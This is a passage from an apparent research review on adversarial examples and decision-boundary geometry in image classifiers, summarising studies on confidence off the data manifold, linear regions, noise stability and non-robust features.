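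For images, they measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to distinguish the training images from the new ones, using features from another network. The average probability it gave to the correct answer on the new images is the out-of-distribution (OOD) score. A score of 0.5 means the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means perfect separation. They measured distance from the constant prediction with the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. With ten equally common classes, the divergence is 0 for a prediction of 10% each, about 1.76 if one class has 90% and the others share the rest equally, and 2.30 for complete certainty.

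As the OOD score rose, this distance fell for most datasets, network types and loss functions. Kang and colleagues calculated the divergence for each input before averaging, so confident predictions of different classes couldn't cancel out and look like uncertainty. The Amazon result is weaker evidence because they kept only the shifted reviews that the network misclassified. Networks are often less confident on their mistakes, so this selection could produce some of the drift by itself.

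Kang and colleagues explain the drift by the size of the network's activations. Each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and familiar inputs produce activations that lie mostly along them. Unfamiliar inputs produce activations that match these directions less well, so the activations shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mainly on the network's constant terms, which alone gave almost exactly the constant prediction in their experiments. They saw similar patterns in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation, so layer normalisation is not needed to explain the drift.

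Adversarial examples were an exception. Kang and colleagues applied FGSM to an MNIST classifier and found that the resulting images had a higher OOD score than the clean test images, but the classifier's predictions on them were farther from the constant. The adversarial images also produced larger activations in every layer that Kang and colleagues measured. They suggest that the attack aligns the activations more closely with the network's weights.

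Random-looking changes can have this effect too. The same researchers added impulse noise to photographs of faces and tested a network that estimates age. As the noise increased, the network's activations grew, and its age predictions rose and moved farther from its constant prediction. The researchers suspect that the network treats uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the photographs had the opposite effect on both the predictions and the activations.

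### Why unfamiliar and adversarial inputs can differ

The two patterns are compatible because confidence depends on the direction in which an input leaves the data. Suppose a linear classifier uses a single feature, which is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. If the logit gap is 5 times that feature, the classifier's confidence on the data is 0.993. An ordinary shift, such as blur, might reduce the feature of a class A image from 1 to 0.2, which lowers confidence to 0.73. An adversarial perturbation might change it from 1 to −1.5, which gives the wrong class a confidence of 0.9994. Making the blurred image ten times as bright would raise its feature to 2 and the classifier's confidence to 0.99995.

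Scaling also explains why the theorems don't conflict. Kang and colleagues prove that the output can become small for unfamiliar inputs in deep ReLU networks without constant terms in their hidden layers, but only for inputs of length at most 1. In a ReLU network with no constant terms at all, multiplying the input by 10 also multiplies every logit by 10. The network can therefore have low confidence on an unfamiliar input and still approach certainty as that input is scaled up, unless the logits are tied.

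Hein and colleagues measured the same networks' confidence on both kinds of input. They made noise images from shuffled pixels or uniform noise, then blurred them and rescaled them to the full brightness range. In attacks on the noise images, they tried to raise confidence by changing each pixel by up to 0.3. For test images, the limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets. The table gives the mean confidence of networks with ordinary training.

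| Training data | Clean test images | Noise | Noise after attack | Test images after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

On all four datasets, confidence was lower on noise than on clean images, as expected from Kang and colleagues' result, but it fell only part of the way towards the constant prediction. On CIFAR-10, mean confidence on noise was still 82.5%, compared with 10% for a prediction that treats all classes equally. After an attack, confidence was close to 100% whether the attack started from noise or a real photograph.

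These attacks are larger than usual. A change of 0.1 to every CIFAR-10 value is about three times the standard budget and has a Euclidean length of 5.5. Each result also covers only the endpoint of a many-step attack, not the points along a straight ray. The table shows that attacks can reach high-confidence inputs from both photographs and noise, but not that confidence rises steadily along the way.

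### Confidence along attacks on generative classifiers

A generative classifier estimates how probable an image is under each class and picks the class with the highest estimate. Researchers can therefore compare the classifier's confidence in a label with its estimate of how typical the image is. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020), Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues trained such classifiers on ImageNet and followed the paths that adversarial attacks took.

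Their network turns each image into a vector z with as many values as the image has. Each class has a centre in the space of these vectors, and images of that class should follow a normal distribution around it. With equally common classes, the classifier chooses the nearest centre. Between a wrong class with centre μⱼ and the right class with centre μᵢ, the logit gap is

½|z − μᵢ|² − ½|z − μⱼ|²

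The squared length of z cancels out, so the gap is linear in z and keeps growing beyond the wrong class's centre. In one dimension, with the right class centred at 0 and the wrong class at 4, the gap is 4z − 8. At the wrong class's centre it is 8, which gives a confidence of 0.9997 in the wrong class. At z = 10 the gap is 32 and confidence is even higher, although this point is six standard deviations from the nearest centre.

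The attacks started from 200 photographs, each with a random target class. The perturbation had to give the target a minimum lead over every other class while staying small. Each attack first crossed into the target's region with the required lead, then reduced the perturbation with the aim of staying there. Mackowiak and colleagues report that the attacks could achieve a high required lead only far outside the original distribution.

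The table compares attacks that needed a lead of just 0.01 with attacks that sought the largest lead possible. Higher values of the setting β make training emphasise classification more relative to modelling the images. The detection score is the area under the ROC curve for a test of whether an image's estimated probability is unusual. ResNet-50 is an ordinary classifier without such a test.

| Model | Confidence (lead of 0.01) | Average pixel change | Detection | Confidence (largest lead) | Average pixel change | Detection |
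|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 100% | 0.016 | 91.7% | 100% | 0.180 | 100% |
| β = 2 | 99.99% | 0.014 | 77.3% | 100% | 0.181 | 100% |
| β = 8 | 72.2% | 0.009 | 65.0% | 100% | 0.109 | 100% |
| β = 32 | 59.3% | 0.008 | 77.6% | 100% | 0.061 | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.7% | 0.008 | none | 100% | 0.056 | none |

For ResNet-50, raising mean confidence from 66.7% to 100% took perturbations seven times as large. Reaching the largest lead on the generative classifiers also took much larger perturbations, which the test detected almost perfectly at every setting except β = 16, where its score was 72.7%. Each attack could use a new direction to reach the larger lead, so the comparison doesn't show how confidence changes along a fixed direction.

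An attack can also produce high confidence without requiring a large lead. The models with β = 1 and β = 2 were almost certain of the wrong class even when the attack required a lead of only 0.01. According to Mackowiak and colleagues, confidence rose in the second stage, when the attack was only trying to shrink the perturbation. Shrinking it moved the image back towards the original photograph and into a region where the models were more confident.

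These high-confidence images weren't always detected as unusual, either. In another version of the attack, the perturbation also had to evade the test for unusual images. With β = 2 and a required lead of 0.01, confidence in the wrong class stayed at 99.99%, while the detection score fell to 36.8%, worse than guessing. The attacked images had lower contrast, which is known to make such models overestimate how probable an image is, so they may still have been far from the true distribution of photographs even though the classifier rated them as typical.

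## How often the predicted class changes away from the data

The claim that the predicted class "changes quickly" off the manifold is about how often the class changes, but much of the evidence cited for it doesn't measure that. For example, high confidence at one point on a ray doesn't show how many classes were predicted along the ray before that point, or how soon the prediction will change after it.

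### Linear regions, steep slopes and changes of class

A ray can pass through many linear regions, the logits can change steeply along it, and the predicted class can change often, but none of these implies the others.

Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 5 at the image. The ray then passes through ten linear regions, each 0.3 long. The lead falls in every region, but the rate changes from one region to the next.

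| Linear region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the lead | −1 | −4 | −2 | −6 | −3 | −5 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Lead at the end | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −2.2 | −3.4 | −4.0 |

The slope changes nine times, but the predicted class changes only once, at s = 1.54. At s = 3, confidence in the wrong class is 0.982. The slope is steepest in the fourth region, where the class doesn't change.

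Ten linear regions could also produce ten changes of class. If the lead started at 1 and its slope alternated between −4 and +4 in regions 0.5 long, the lead would swing between 1 and −1 and cross zero in every region. With two classes, the number of linear regions is therefore an upper limit on the number of class changes, but the actual number can be far lower.

Steeper logits don't necessarily make the predicted class change more often. Multiplying every logit by 10 makes every slope ten times as steep but doesn't move any boundary. If one class's logit lead over the other falls by 5 per unit of distance, confidence stays below 0.9 for a stretch of 0.88 around the boundary. After the multiplication, that stretch is only 0.088 long, so the prediction seems to change suddenly, though it still changes only once.

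### Counting the linear pieces of a line

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, by Sotoudeh and Thakur, describes an exact method for dividing a line into the segments on which a network is linear. Along the line, the input to each ReLU in the first layer rises or falls at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once, at a point that is easy to calculate.

They illustrate this with a network of two ReLUs that assesses a loan applicant. Along the line, the applicant's age rises from 20 to 30 and their income rises from $30,000 to $50,000. The first unit's input goes from −1 to 2, so the unit switches on a third of the way along. The second unit's input goes from 4 to −2, so the unit switches off two thirds of the way along, which leaves the line in three pieces. In a deeper network, each piece is still straight when it reaches the next layer, so the method repeats the calculation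 there and divides the pieces further.

On a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, the exact method found a stretch of "strong left" inside a longer stretch of "weak left". Evenly spaced samples along the same line had missed the "strong left" stretch. Sampling points along a ray can miss narrow decision regions in the same way, so it gives only a minimum for the number of class changes.

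For three CIFAR-10 networks, a line from a black image to a test image had about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces on average.

Sotoudeh and Thakur then compared the line from an image to its FGSM example with a line of the same length in a random direction. For one standard network, the FGSM line had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as the random line. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so the FGSM line had no more pieces than the random one for about a quarter of the images.

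Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that the linear explanation can hold even if an image and its adversarial example are in different linear regions, as long as the gradient stays roughly constant between them.

The gradient in the later pieces differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average, with each piece weighted by its length. This error is a more serious problem for the linear explanation than the number of pieces.

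The 250% figure combines changes in the gradient's direction and length. A gradient that kept its direction but grew to 3.5 times its original length would also have an error of 250%, and the attack would then work better than the linear approximation predicts. If the comparison used the gradient of the loss, some growth in length would occur even in an exactly linear two-class network, because the loss gradient grows fifty-fold as confidence in the right class falls from 0.99 to 0.5.

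The results refute the strictest form of the linear explanation for these networks. They also cast doubt on the claim that the gradient at the image describes the network well all the way to the FGSM example. They don't refute the claim that adversarial examples lie in broad regions of stable wrong predictions, because that claim is about changes of class. The FGSM line that Sotoudeh and Thakur plot has many pieces but only one marked change of class, much like the ten-region example.

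Networks trained for robustness had fewer pieces over the same distance, as few as a fifth as many. The largest reductions came from DiffAI, which trains a network using guaranteed bounds on its outputs throughout a neighbourhood of each image. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, robustness reduces the number of pieces, or something else causes both.

### Sensitivity near the data and away from it

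Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared a network's behaviour near its training images with its behaviour elsewhere. They used a fully connected MNIST network that labelled every training image correctly, and moved the input around three kinds of ellipse:

- a random ellipse, which almost certainly passes nowhere near real digits;
- an ellipse through three training images of different digits;
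- an ellipse through three training images of the same digit.

The researchers counted how often hidden units switched on or off along each ellipse. They also measured the size of the Jacobian, a table of how fast each class probability changes with each pixel value. When the Jacobian is larger, a small random change to the input typically changes the probabilities more.

Both measures dropped sharply near the training images. Between the images, both were higher on the ellipse through images of different digits than on the ellipse through images of the same digit. Along random ellipses, both stayed roughly constant.

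This is some of the best evidence that networks behave differently off the manifold, and it partly supports the irregular view. The network is more sensitive away from its training images and has more densely packed linear regions there. But sensitivity was uniform along the random ellipses, so it didn't keep increasing with distance from the data.

The Jacobian results also depend on confidence. With two classes, the probability changes 250 times as fast at a confidence of 0.5 as at 0.999, even if the logits change at the same rate. Training images usually get high confidence, which alone would make their Jacobians small. The count of switching units doesn't depend on confidence, and it also dropped near the training images.

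Neither measure counts how often the predicted class changes. A closed path through three correctly classified images of different digits must cross at least three class boundaries, while a path through three images of the same digit needn't cross any. Some of the difference between these two ellipses therefore comes from the choice of images.

A classifier can also be wrong about an image when small changes to the image barely affect the predicted probabilities. Novak and colleagues found that the test images with the largest Jacobians were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had Jacobians many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images.

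### Adding noise to adversarial examples

Several groups have tested the pocket hypothesis by adding random noise to adversarial images and checking whether the predicted class changes.

In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle used 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: logistic regression and a convolutional network on MNIST, and the convolutional network OverFeat on ImageNet. They made 100 copies of each image at each noise level, and the levels ranged from about 0.2 to 5.7 times the size of the adversarial perturbation.

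Noise had to be considerably larger than the adversarial perturbation to move all the adversarial images out of the wrong class, especially on ImageNet. The original images were much more stable under noise than the adversarial ones. Tabacof and Valle concluded that adversarial regions are not isolated, but are less well behaved than the regions around correctly classified images.

Slight noise returned more of the adversarial images to the right class for logistic regression than for the convolutional MNIST network. Logistic regression has flat boundaries, so it can't have the small pockets in dispute. Noise probably returned its adversarial images to the right class easily because the attack stops just past the boundary.

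He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, separated the effect of stopping near the boundary from the effect of the region's size. They ran three attacks. The first minimises the perturbation and stops just past the boundary. The second, OptMargin, has to go a little further past the boundary because it also requires 19 slightly shifted copies of the image to be misclassified. The third is FGSM.

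They then classified each image by majority vote over 100 randomly perturbed copies. The table shows results for ordinarily trained networks, with average perturbation sizes converted to Euclidean length.

| Dataset and attack | Perturbation length | Correct without vote | Correct with vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, minimal | 2.0 | 0% | 95% |
| MNIST, OptMargin | 4.4 | 0% | 1% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 6.1 | 9% | 16% |
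| CIFAR-10, minimal | 0.18 | 0% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, OptMargin | 0.25 | 0% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 1.74 | 17% | 16% |

On CIFAR-10, the vote recovered the right class for 71% of the minimal examples. Making the perturbation 37% longer reduced this to 5%, although the random changes used for the vote had a typical length of 0.64, more than twice that of the perturbation. Voting made no real difference to the FGSM examples. A small pocket wouldn't behave like this, because a slightly longer perturbation would soon carry the image out the other side.

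He and colleagues also searched outwards from each image in 1,000 random perpendicular directions on CIFAR-10, and in 784 such directions and their opposites on MNIST. In each direction they recorded the distance to the first change of class and the new class. Around the minimal examples, the class changed within a short distance in most directions, usually back to the original class. The boundaries around OptMargin and FGSM examples were farther away, but these examples were still less stable than natural images. On MNIST, a second network given only the recorded distances and classes could distinguish OptMargin examples from natural images with 90.4% accuracy.

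On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues checked the predicted class at intervals of about 0.43, more than twice the average length of the minimal perturbation, so they could have missed narrow regions where the class changed. They also stopped searching at the first change they found.

### Persistence under increasing noise

*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2024) measures stability as persistence. An image's persistence is the largest noise level up to which at least 70% of noisy copies keep its class, with noise measured as the standard deviation per pixel value. The table compares persistence with the average perturbation size, also per pixel value.

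| Network | Perturbation size | Persistence of natural images | Persistence of adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer, weak regularisation | 0.123 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| MNIST, one layer, strong regularisation | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 32 channels | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.084 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.0194 | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
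| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.0154 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

In the convolutional networks, adversarial images were much less stable than natural ones, by a factor of nine for the MNIST network in the table and thirteen for VGG-16, a larger network than AlexNet. In the one-layer networks, adversarial images were more stable. Bell and colleagues explain that fooling such simple models requires such a large perturbation that the adversarial image is often more stable than a natural one.

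The convolutional MNIST network's adversarial images tolerated noise about three quarters as large as the perturbation that created them. For AlexNet the figure was about a quarter, and for VGG-16 only about one fourteenth. The VGG-16 result is the best evidence in these experiments for narrow adversarial regions.

Bell and colleagues also added increasing amounts of noise to adversarial images. For a goldfinch image that VGG-16 labelled "indigo bunting", the bunting label soon became rare as the noise grew. The goldfinch label came back briefly, and then other classes replaced it. In some other examples, the original class never became the most common again. Several classes therefore lie near an adversarial image. But each noisy copy lies in a different direction from that image, so the results don't show that the class changes repeatedly along any one ray.

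Finally, they measured persistence along the straight line from the goldfinch photograph to its adversarial version. Persistence fell abruptly at the decision boundary. If the boundary were flat, an image just beyond it would be about as stable as one just before it, so they inferred that the boundary curves in a way that favours the original class.

### Low stability without small pockets

A very slight curve in the class boundary can produce a large difference in stability. Suppose the wrong class fills a ball of radius 20 in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10. An attack moves an image from 0.1 outside the ball to 0.1 inside it. We then add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel value to both the original and the attacked image.

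The noise has a length of about 2.8, and almost all of it runs parallel to the ball's surface at the point where the attack entered. Because the surface curves away, moving 2.8 in that direction takes an image about 0.19 farther from the ball's center. About 97% of the noisy copies of the adversarial image end up outside the ball, back in the right class, while almost none of the copies of the original image end up inside. With a flat boundary, about 2% would cross in each direction.

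A ray through the centre of the ball stays inside it for 40 units, 23 times the length of a perturbation at the usual 8/255 budget. An adversarial example can therefore be very unstable under noise even though the class changes only twice along the whole ray.

This may also explain an odd result in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*. On ImageNet, the 100 noisy copies of an image usually either all kept its class or all switched. In so many dimensions, random noise of a given strength always has nearly the same length. When the boundary is slightly curved, the noise therefore moves almost every copy by the same amount relative to the boundary, so the copies tend to cross together or not at all.

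Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, analyse how the shape of an adversarial region affects how well noise works as a defence. For a fixed volume of adversarial inputs, noise is most effective if they form thin filaments and least effective if they form a ball centred on the adversarial example. Noise succeeded in their experiments, but we can't infer from this which shape adversarial regions have in standard networks, because they also trained their networks on noisy images.

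Two detectors from 2019 use differences in stability to identify adversarial examples. One, by Roth and colleagues, adds noise to an input and checks how the logits shift, according to Bell and colleagues. Roth and colleagues observed that adversarial examples often lie in cones, outside which the network predicts the original class again. A cone can be narrow near the image and still extend far from it, so this observation is also consistent with a long stretch of wrong predictions along the ray.

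Hu and colleagues' detector takes a few steps along the gradient and checks whether the class changes. The input is probably natural if its class changes quickly and probably adversarial if it doesn't. If adversarial inputs lay in tiny pockets, we would expect the opposite, because a few well-aimed steps should quickly lead out of the pocket.

Attackers can also influence which classes are predicted near an adversarial example. Hosseini and colleagues designed an attack that imitates the logits of natural images, so that adding noise to the adversarial image moves the prediction towards some other class instead of the true one. The shift towards the true class that Roth and colleagues detect therefore depends partly on the attack.

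### Boundaries in up to 50 directions

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how closely the boundary surrounds an image in many directions at once. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. For each image they did the following:

1. Find the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class.
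2. Find the shortest one that is perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50.
3. Choose 100 random directions within the space that these perturbations span, and search each direction for the boundary.

The experiments covered two ResNet architectures, each with ordinary and adversarial training. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly, but less than proportionally, with the number of directions. Most of the growth came in the first few directions. For the standard network, a person could notice the perturbations only beyond the fiftieth direction.

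The boundary was usually about as close in directions between the chosen perturbations as along them, but it was sometimes much farther away. This happened less often in the adversarially trained network, where the boundary was farther away overall.

Paiton and colleagues conclude that the boundary is close to natural images throughout large, continuous subspaces. They say this contradicts both the pocket hypothesis and the idea that adversarial examples come from sharp protrusions in the boundary.

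A flat boundary couldn't produce these results either. The shortest perturbation would be perpendicular to the boundary, so any perturbation at right angles to it would run parallel to the boundary and never cross it. If each of the nine other classes had its own flat boundary, the search could find at most nine directions. It found up to 50, so the boundary bends or consists of many pieces with different orientations.

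The distances may also be too low on average, because Paiton and colleagues reported a distance only if the search found a boundary before any pixel value left its valid range. The search found one in at least 40% of the sampled directions for the standard network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one. In the remaining directions, the boundary may be much farther away.

The curvature measurements cover 50 of the images. Positive curvature means that the boundary wraps around the image, and negative curvature means that it bends away, like the surface of the ball in the example above. Every boundary point had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others. Near natural images, the boundaries of standard networks tended to have negative curvature on average, the kind that makes adversarial images less stable than natural ones.

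The boundary was also more curved between an image and its adversarial example than between two test images. It was more curved within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary. These results come from networks with smooth units, and Paiton and colleagues leave ReLU networks to future work.

They also recorded which wrong classes the search reached and calculated their entropy. Entropy is 0 if every direction leads to the same class, and highest if all nine wrong classes are equally common. For the standard network, it ranged from 1.01 for cars to 1.79 for trucks. If these values use natural logarithms, as is common in machine learning, they correspond to about three to six equally common classes.

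Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes, with the largest rise for deer (from 1.41 to 1.98). It lowered the entropy for birds (from 1.72 to 1.59) and ships (from 1.74 to 1.39). Different directions from an image therefore lead to several wrong classes, even when the network is robust.

But Paiton and colleagues searched only for the first boundary in each direction and didn't count the classes beyond it. Their results show that wrong predictions are easy to reach in many directions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they occur only in isolated pockets, but not how far each wrong prediction extends. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They found that random combinations of adversarial directions nearly always made an MNIST network misclassify images, although they tested only combinations of one fixed length.

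### How much boundary there is

The amount of decision boundary in a region is another measure of how often the class changes there. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate this amount by choosing random points and using FGSM to check whether each one lies within a tiny distance of a boundary. If that distance is small enough, the share of points within it is proportional to the boundary's surface area.

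The experiments used networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 with different dropout rates. In the convolutional networks, the amount of decision boundary around the training images was lowest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy, while the amount in the gaps between classes generally rose with dropout. Fully connected networks gave less consistent results.

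Good convolutional classifiers therefore tend to have relatively little decision boundary near their training images, which fits the low sensitivity that Novak and colleagues found there. Burfitt and colleagues tried to measure the boundary throughout the pixel cube too, but left out those results because they were too noisy. They note that FGSM works poorly far from the data, where the gradient is often too small to use. Their study therefore provides little evidence about how much boundary there is off the manifold.

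A boundary's surface area determines how often a random line crosses it. The average number of crossings per unit of length is the boundary's area per unit of volume, multiplied by a factor that accounts for the angle between the line and the boundary. For a random direction in n dimensions, this factor is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.014 for CIFAR-10.

Suppose 10% of the points in a region of the space lie within a distance of 0.1 of a boundary. The boundary area per unit of volume is then about 0.1/(2 × 0.1) = 0.5, and a random line crosses a boundary about 0.5 × 0.014 = 0.007 times per unit of length, or about once every 139 units. This distance is two and a half times the diagonal of the pixel cube. A path that crossed every boundary at a right angle would cross one every 2 units.

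A random ray can stay in one class for a long distance even if there is a lot of decision boundary around it. Adversarial directions point much more directly at the nearest boundary, so we can't use random rays to estimate how often the class changes along adversarial directions.

### Many regions and few crossings

*Multi-attacks* found that a single perturbation can change the predicted classes of up to hundreds of images, each to a separately chosen class. From the number of images that one perturbation could control, it estimated that around 10¹⁰⁰ regions of confident predictions surround each image in input space, though the estimate could be off by many powers of ten.

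This estimate depends on assumptions about how the regions around different images are related. Suppose each of 100 images has one flat boundary near it, and the boundaries face in independent directions. A single perturbation added to all of them can then put each image on either side of its boundary, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of labels, even though each image has only two regions around it. Controlling many images at once therefore doesn't by itself prove that any one of them has an enormous number of regions nearby.

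*Multi-attacks* also produced attacks in which the predicted class changes with the strength of the perturbation, and others that keep the same class over a range of strengths. The first kind shows that some rays pass through several classes in a short distance, at least if an attacker optimises them to do so. It doesn't show how common such rays are among ordinary adversarial directions.

*Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) plots predictions across planes that each pass through three CIFAR-10 images. Most points on these planes are blends of photographs, so they lie off the data manifold. Networks only just large enough to fit their training data split the planes into many small regions where the predicted class is the same, while very narrow and very wide networks produced relatively few regions.

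Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks*, reported that each class forms one connected region. They looked for paths between images with the same predicted class and found bent paths that stayed in the class, even where a straight line would have left it. Two points with the same label can therefore belong to the same region even if another class lies on the straight line between them. However, testing pairs of images can't rule out a small, separate region somewhere else.

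The total number of regions can be enormous even if the class changes only once or twice along a typical ray, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many regions side by side. Burfitt and colleagues cite a bound on how many random directions can be almost perpendicular to each other. In 3,072 dimensions, it allows more than ten trillion directions with an angle of at least 78 degrees between any two. Each direction could lead into a different region, but a single ray would enter only one of them.

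A two-dimensional plot can make patches of one class look separate even when they join up outside the plane. In the same way, a slice across a horseshoe near its ends shows two unconnected pieces of metal.

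## Whether the predictions off the manifold carry any meaning

People can mean three different things when they call a prediction meaningless:

- a person looking at the image sees nothing of the predicted class;
- the prediction doesn't depend on any pattern that separates the classes in real data;
- the prediction is an accident of one network, and another network trained on the same data would predict something else.

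A prediction can be meaningless in one of these senses but not in the others. Suppose every cat photograph in a dataset has a faint watermark, and a network learns to recognise cats by it. If someone adds the watermark to a photograph of a dog, the network will predict "cat". A person would see only a dog, but the prediction would be based on a real pattern in the data, and other networks trained on the same photographs would probably make the same prediction.

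### Confident predictions for unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would label with high confidence, without requiring them to look like anything. Their evolutionary algorithm stored the highest-confidence image found so far for each class. In each round it picked one of these images at random, changed it slightly and ran it through the network. The new image then replaced the stored image for any class in which it got a higher confidence.

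One version of the search changed pixel values directly, starting from random noise. The other evolved formulas that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns.

| Network | Kind of image | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
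| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The pixel search on ImageNet did worst, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes it still found images that AlexNet assigned to the class with at least 99% confidence. These images look like static, and a person wouldn't guess their labels.

The patterns still have some connection to the data. The one that AlexNet labelled "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. The search only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, so it could leave out the rest of the object.

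To test whether the labels were specific to one network, Nguyen and colleagues gave the patterns to a second network with the same architecture but different starting weights. It chose the same label for 64.4% of the ImageNet patterns and 46.0% of the MNIST patterns, compared with 0.1% and 10% for guessing. But both networks were more than 99% confident in that label for only 6.1% of the ImageNet patterns and 27.3% of the MNIST patterns. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, agreed only 17% to 21% of the time. The labels therefore depend partly on what photographs of a class have in common and partly on the particular network.

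### Useful features that people don't notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial perturbations change patterns that people don't notice but that do predict the class. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature's usefulness is the average of y·f(x), which is high if f is usually positive for the +1 class and negative for the −1 class.

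A feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

average of [ minimum over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the class on clean images but fails this test.

For example, suppose images have two independent features, each normally distributed within each class, and an attacker can move an image by 0.2.

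| | Visible feature | Faint feature |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages | +1 and −1 | +0.1 and −0.1 |
| Variance within each class | 1 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy using this feature alone | 84% | 99.9% |
| Usefulness on clean images | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.57 | −0.95 |

The faint feature predicts the class better than the visible one, but the attacker can reverse it completely. The most accurate linear classifier weights each feature by its class average divided by its variance, so the faint feature gets 100 times the weight of the visible one. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary also relies on a low-variance direction, but in this example that direction carries most of the information about the class.

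### Training a network on adversarial images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested their explanation by training a network on images that all appear to have the wrong label:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule (for example, every cat gets the target "deer").
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network predict the target. On CIFAR-10, its Euclidean length was at most 0.5.
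4. Replace the correct label with the target.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). The table shows accuracy on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, repeated | Restricted ImageNet |
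|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed targets is more surprising than it looks because every cat in the training set is labeled "deer", so what a person sees in each image perfectly predicts its label. A network that learned only this rule would label every clean image of a cat "deer" and score close to 0%.

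The new network must therefore have learned something else, and Ilyas and colleagues infer that it came from the perturbations. They argue that a perturbation towards "deer" contains patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of deer. If the perturbation exploited only an accident of the first network, what the new network learned from it wouldn't have helped it classify clean images.

This could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that did better on clean images, as we would expect if the networks all use similar faint features.

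*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a higher standard for usefulness, arguing that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The accuracies above already suggest that non-robust features are less useful, since networks trained on the original CIFAR-10 images did much better.

### Other explanations of the result

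With random targets, the perturbations might slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and a network can learn from a weak signal if it is consistent. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a linear classifier that could use only ten provably robust features. The classifier correctly labeled 23.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-target images, but only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-target images. Some of the success with random targets may therefore come from robust features, but Goh found no sign of this with fixed targets.

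Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used its predictions to relabel the training images. Removing every correctly labelled image left 18,768 mislabelled ones. A new network trained on these alone classified 49.7% of the clean test images correctly.

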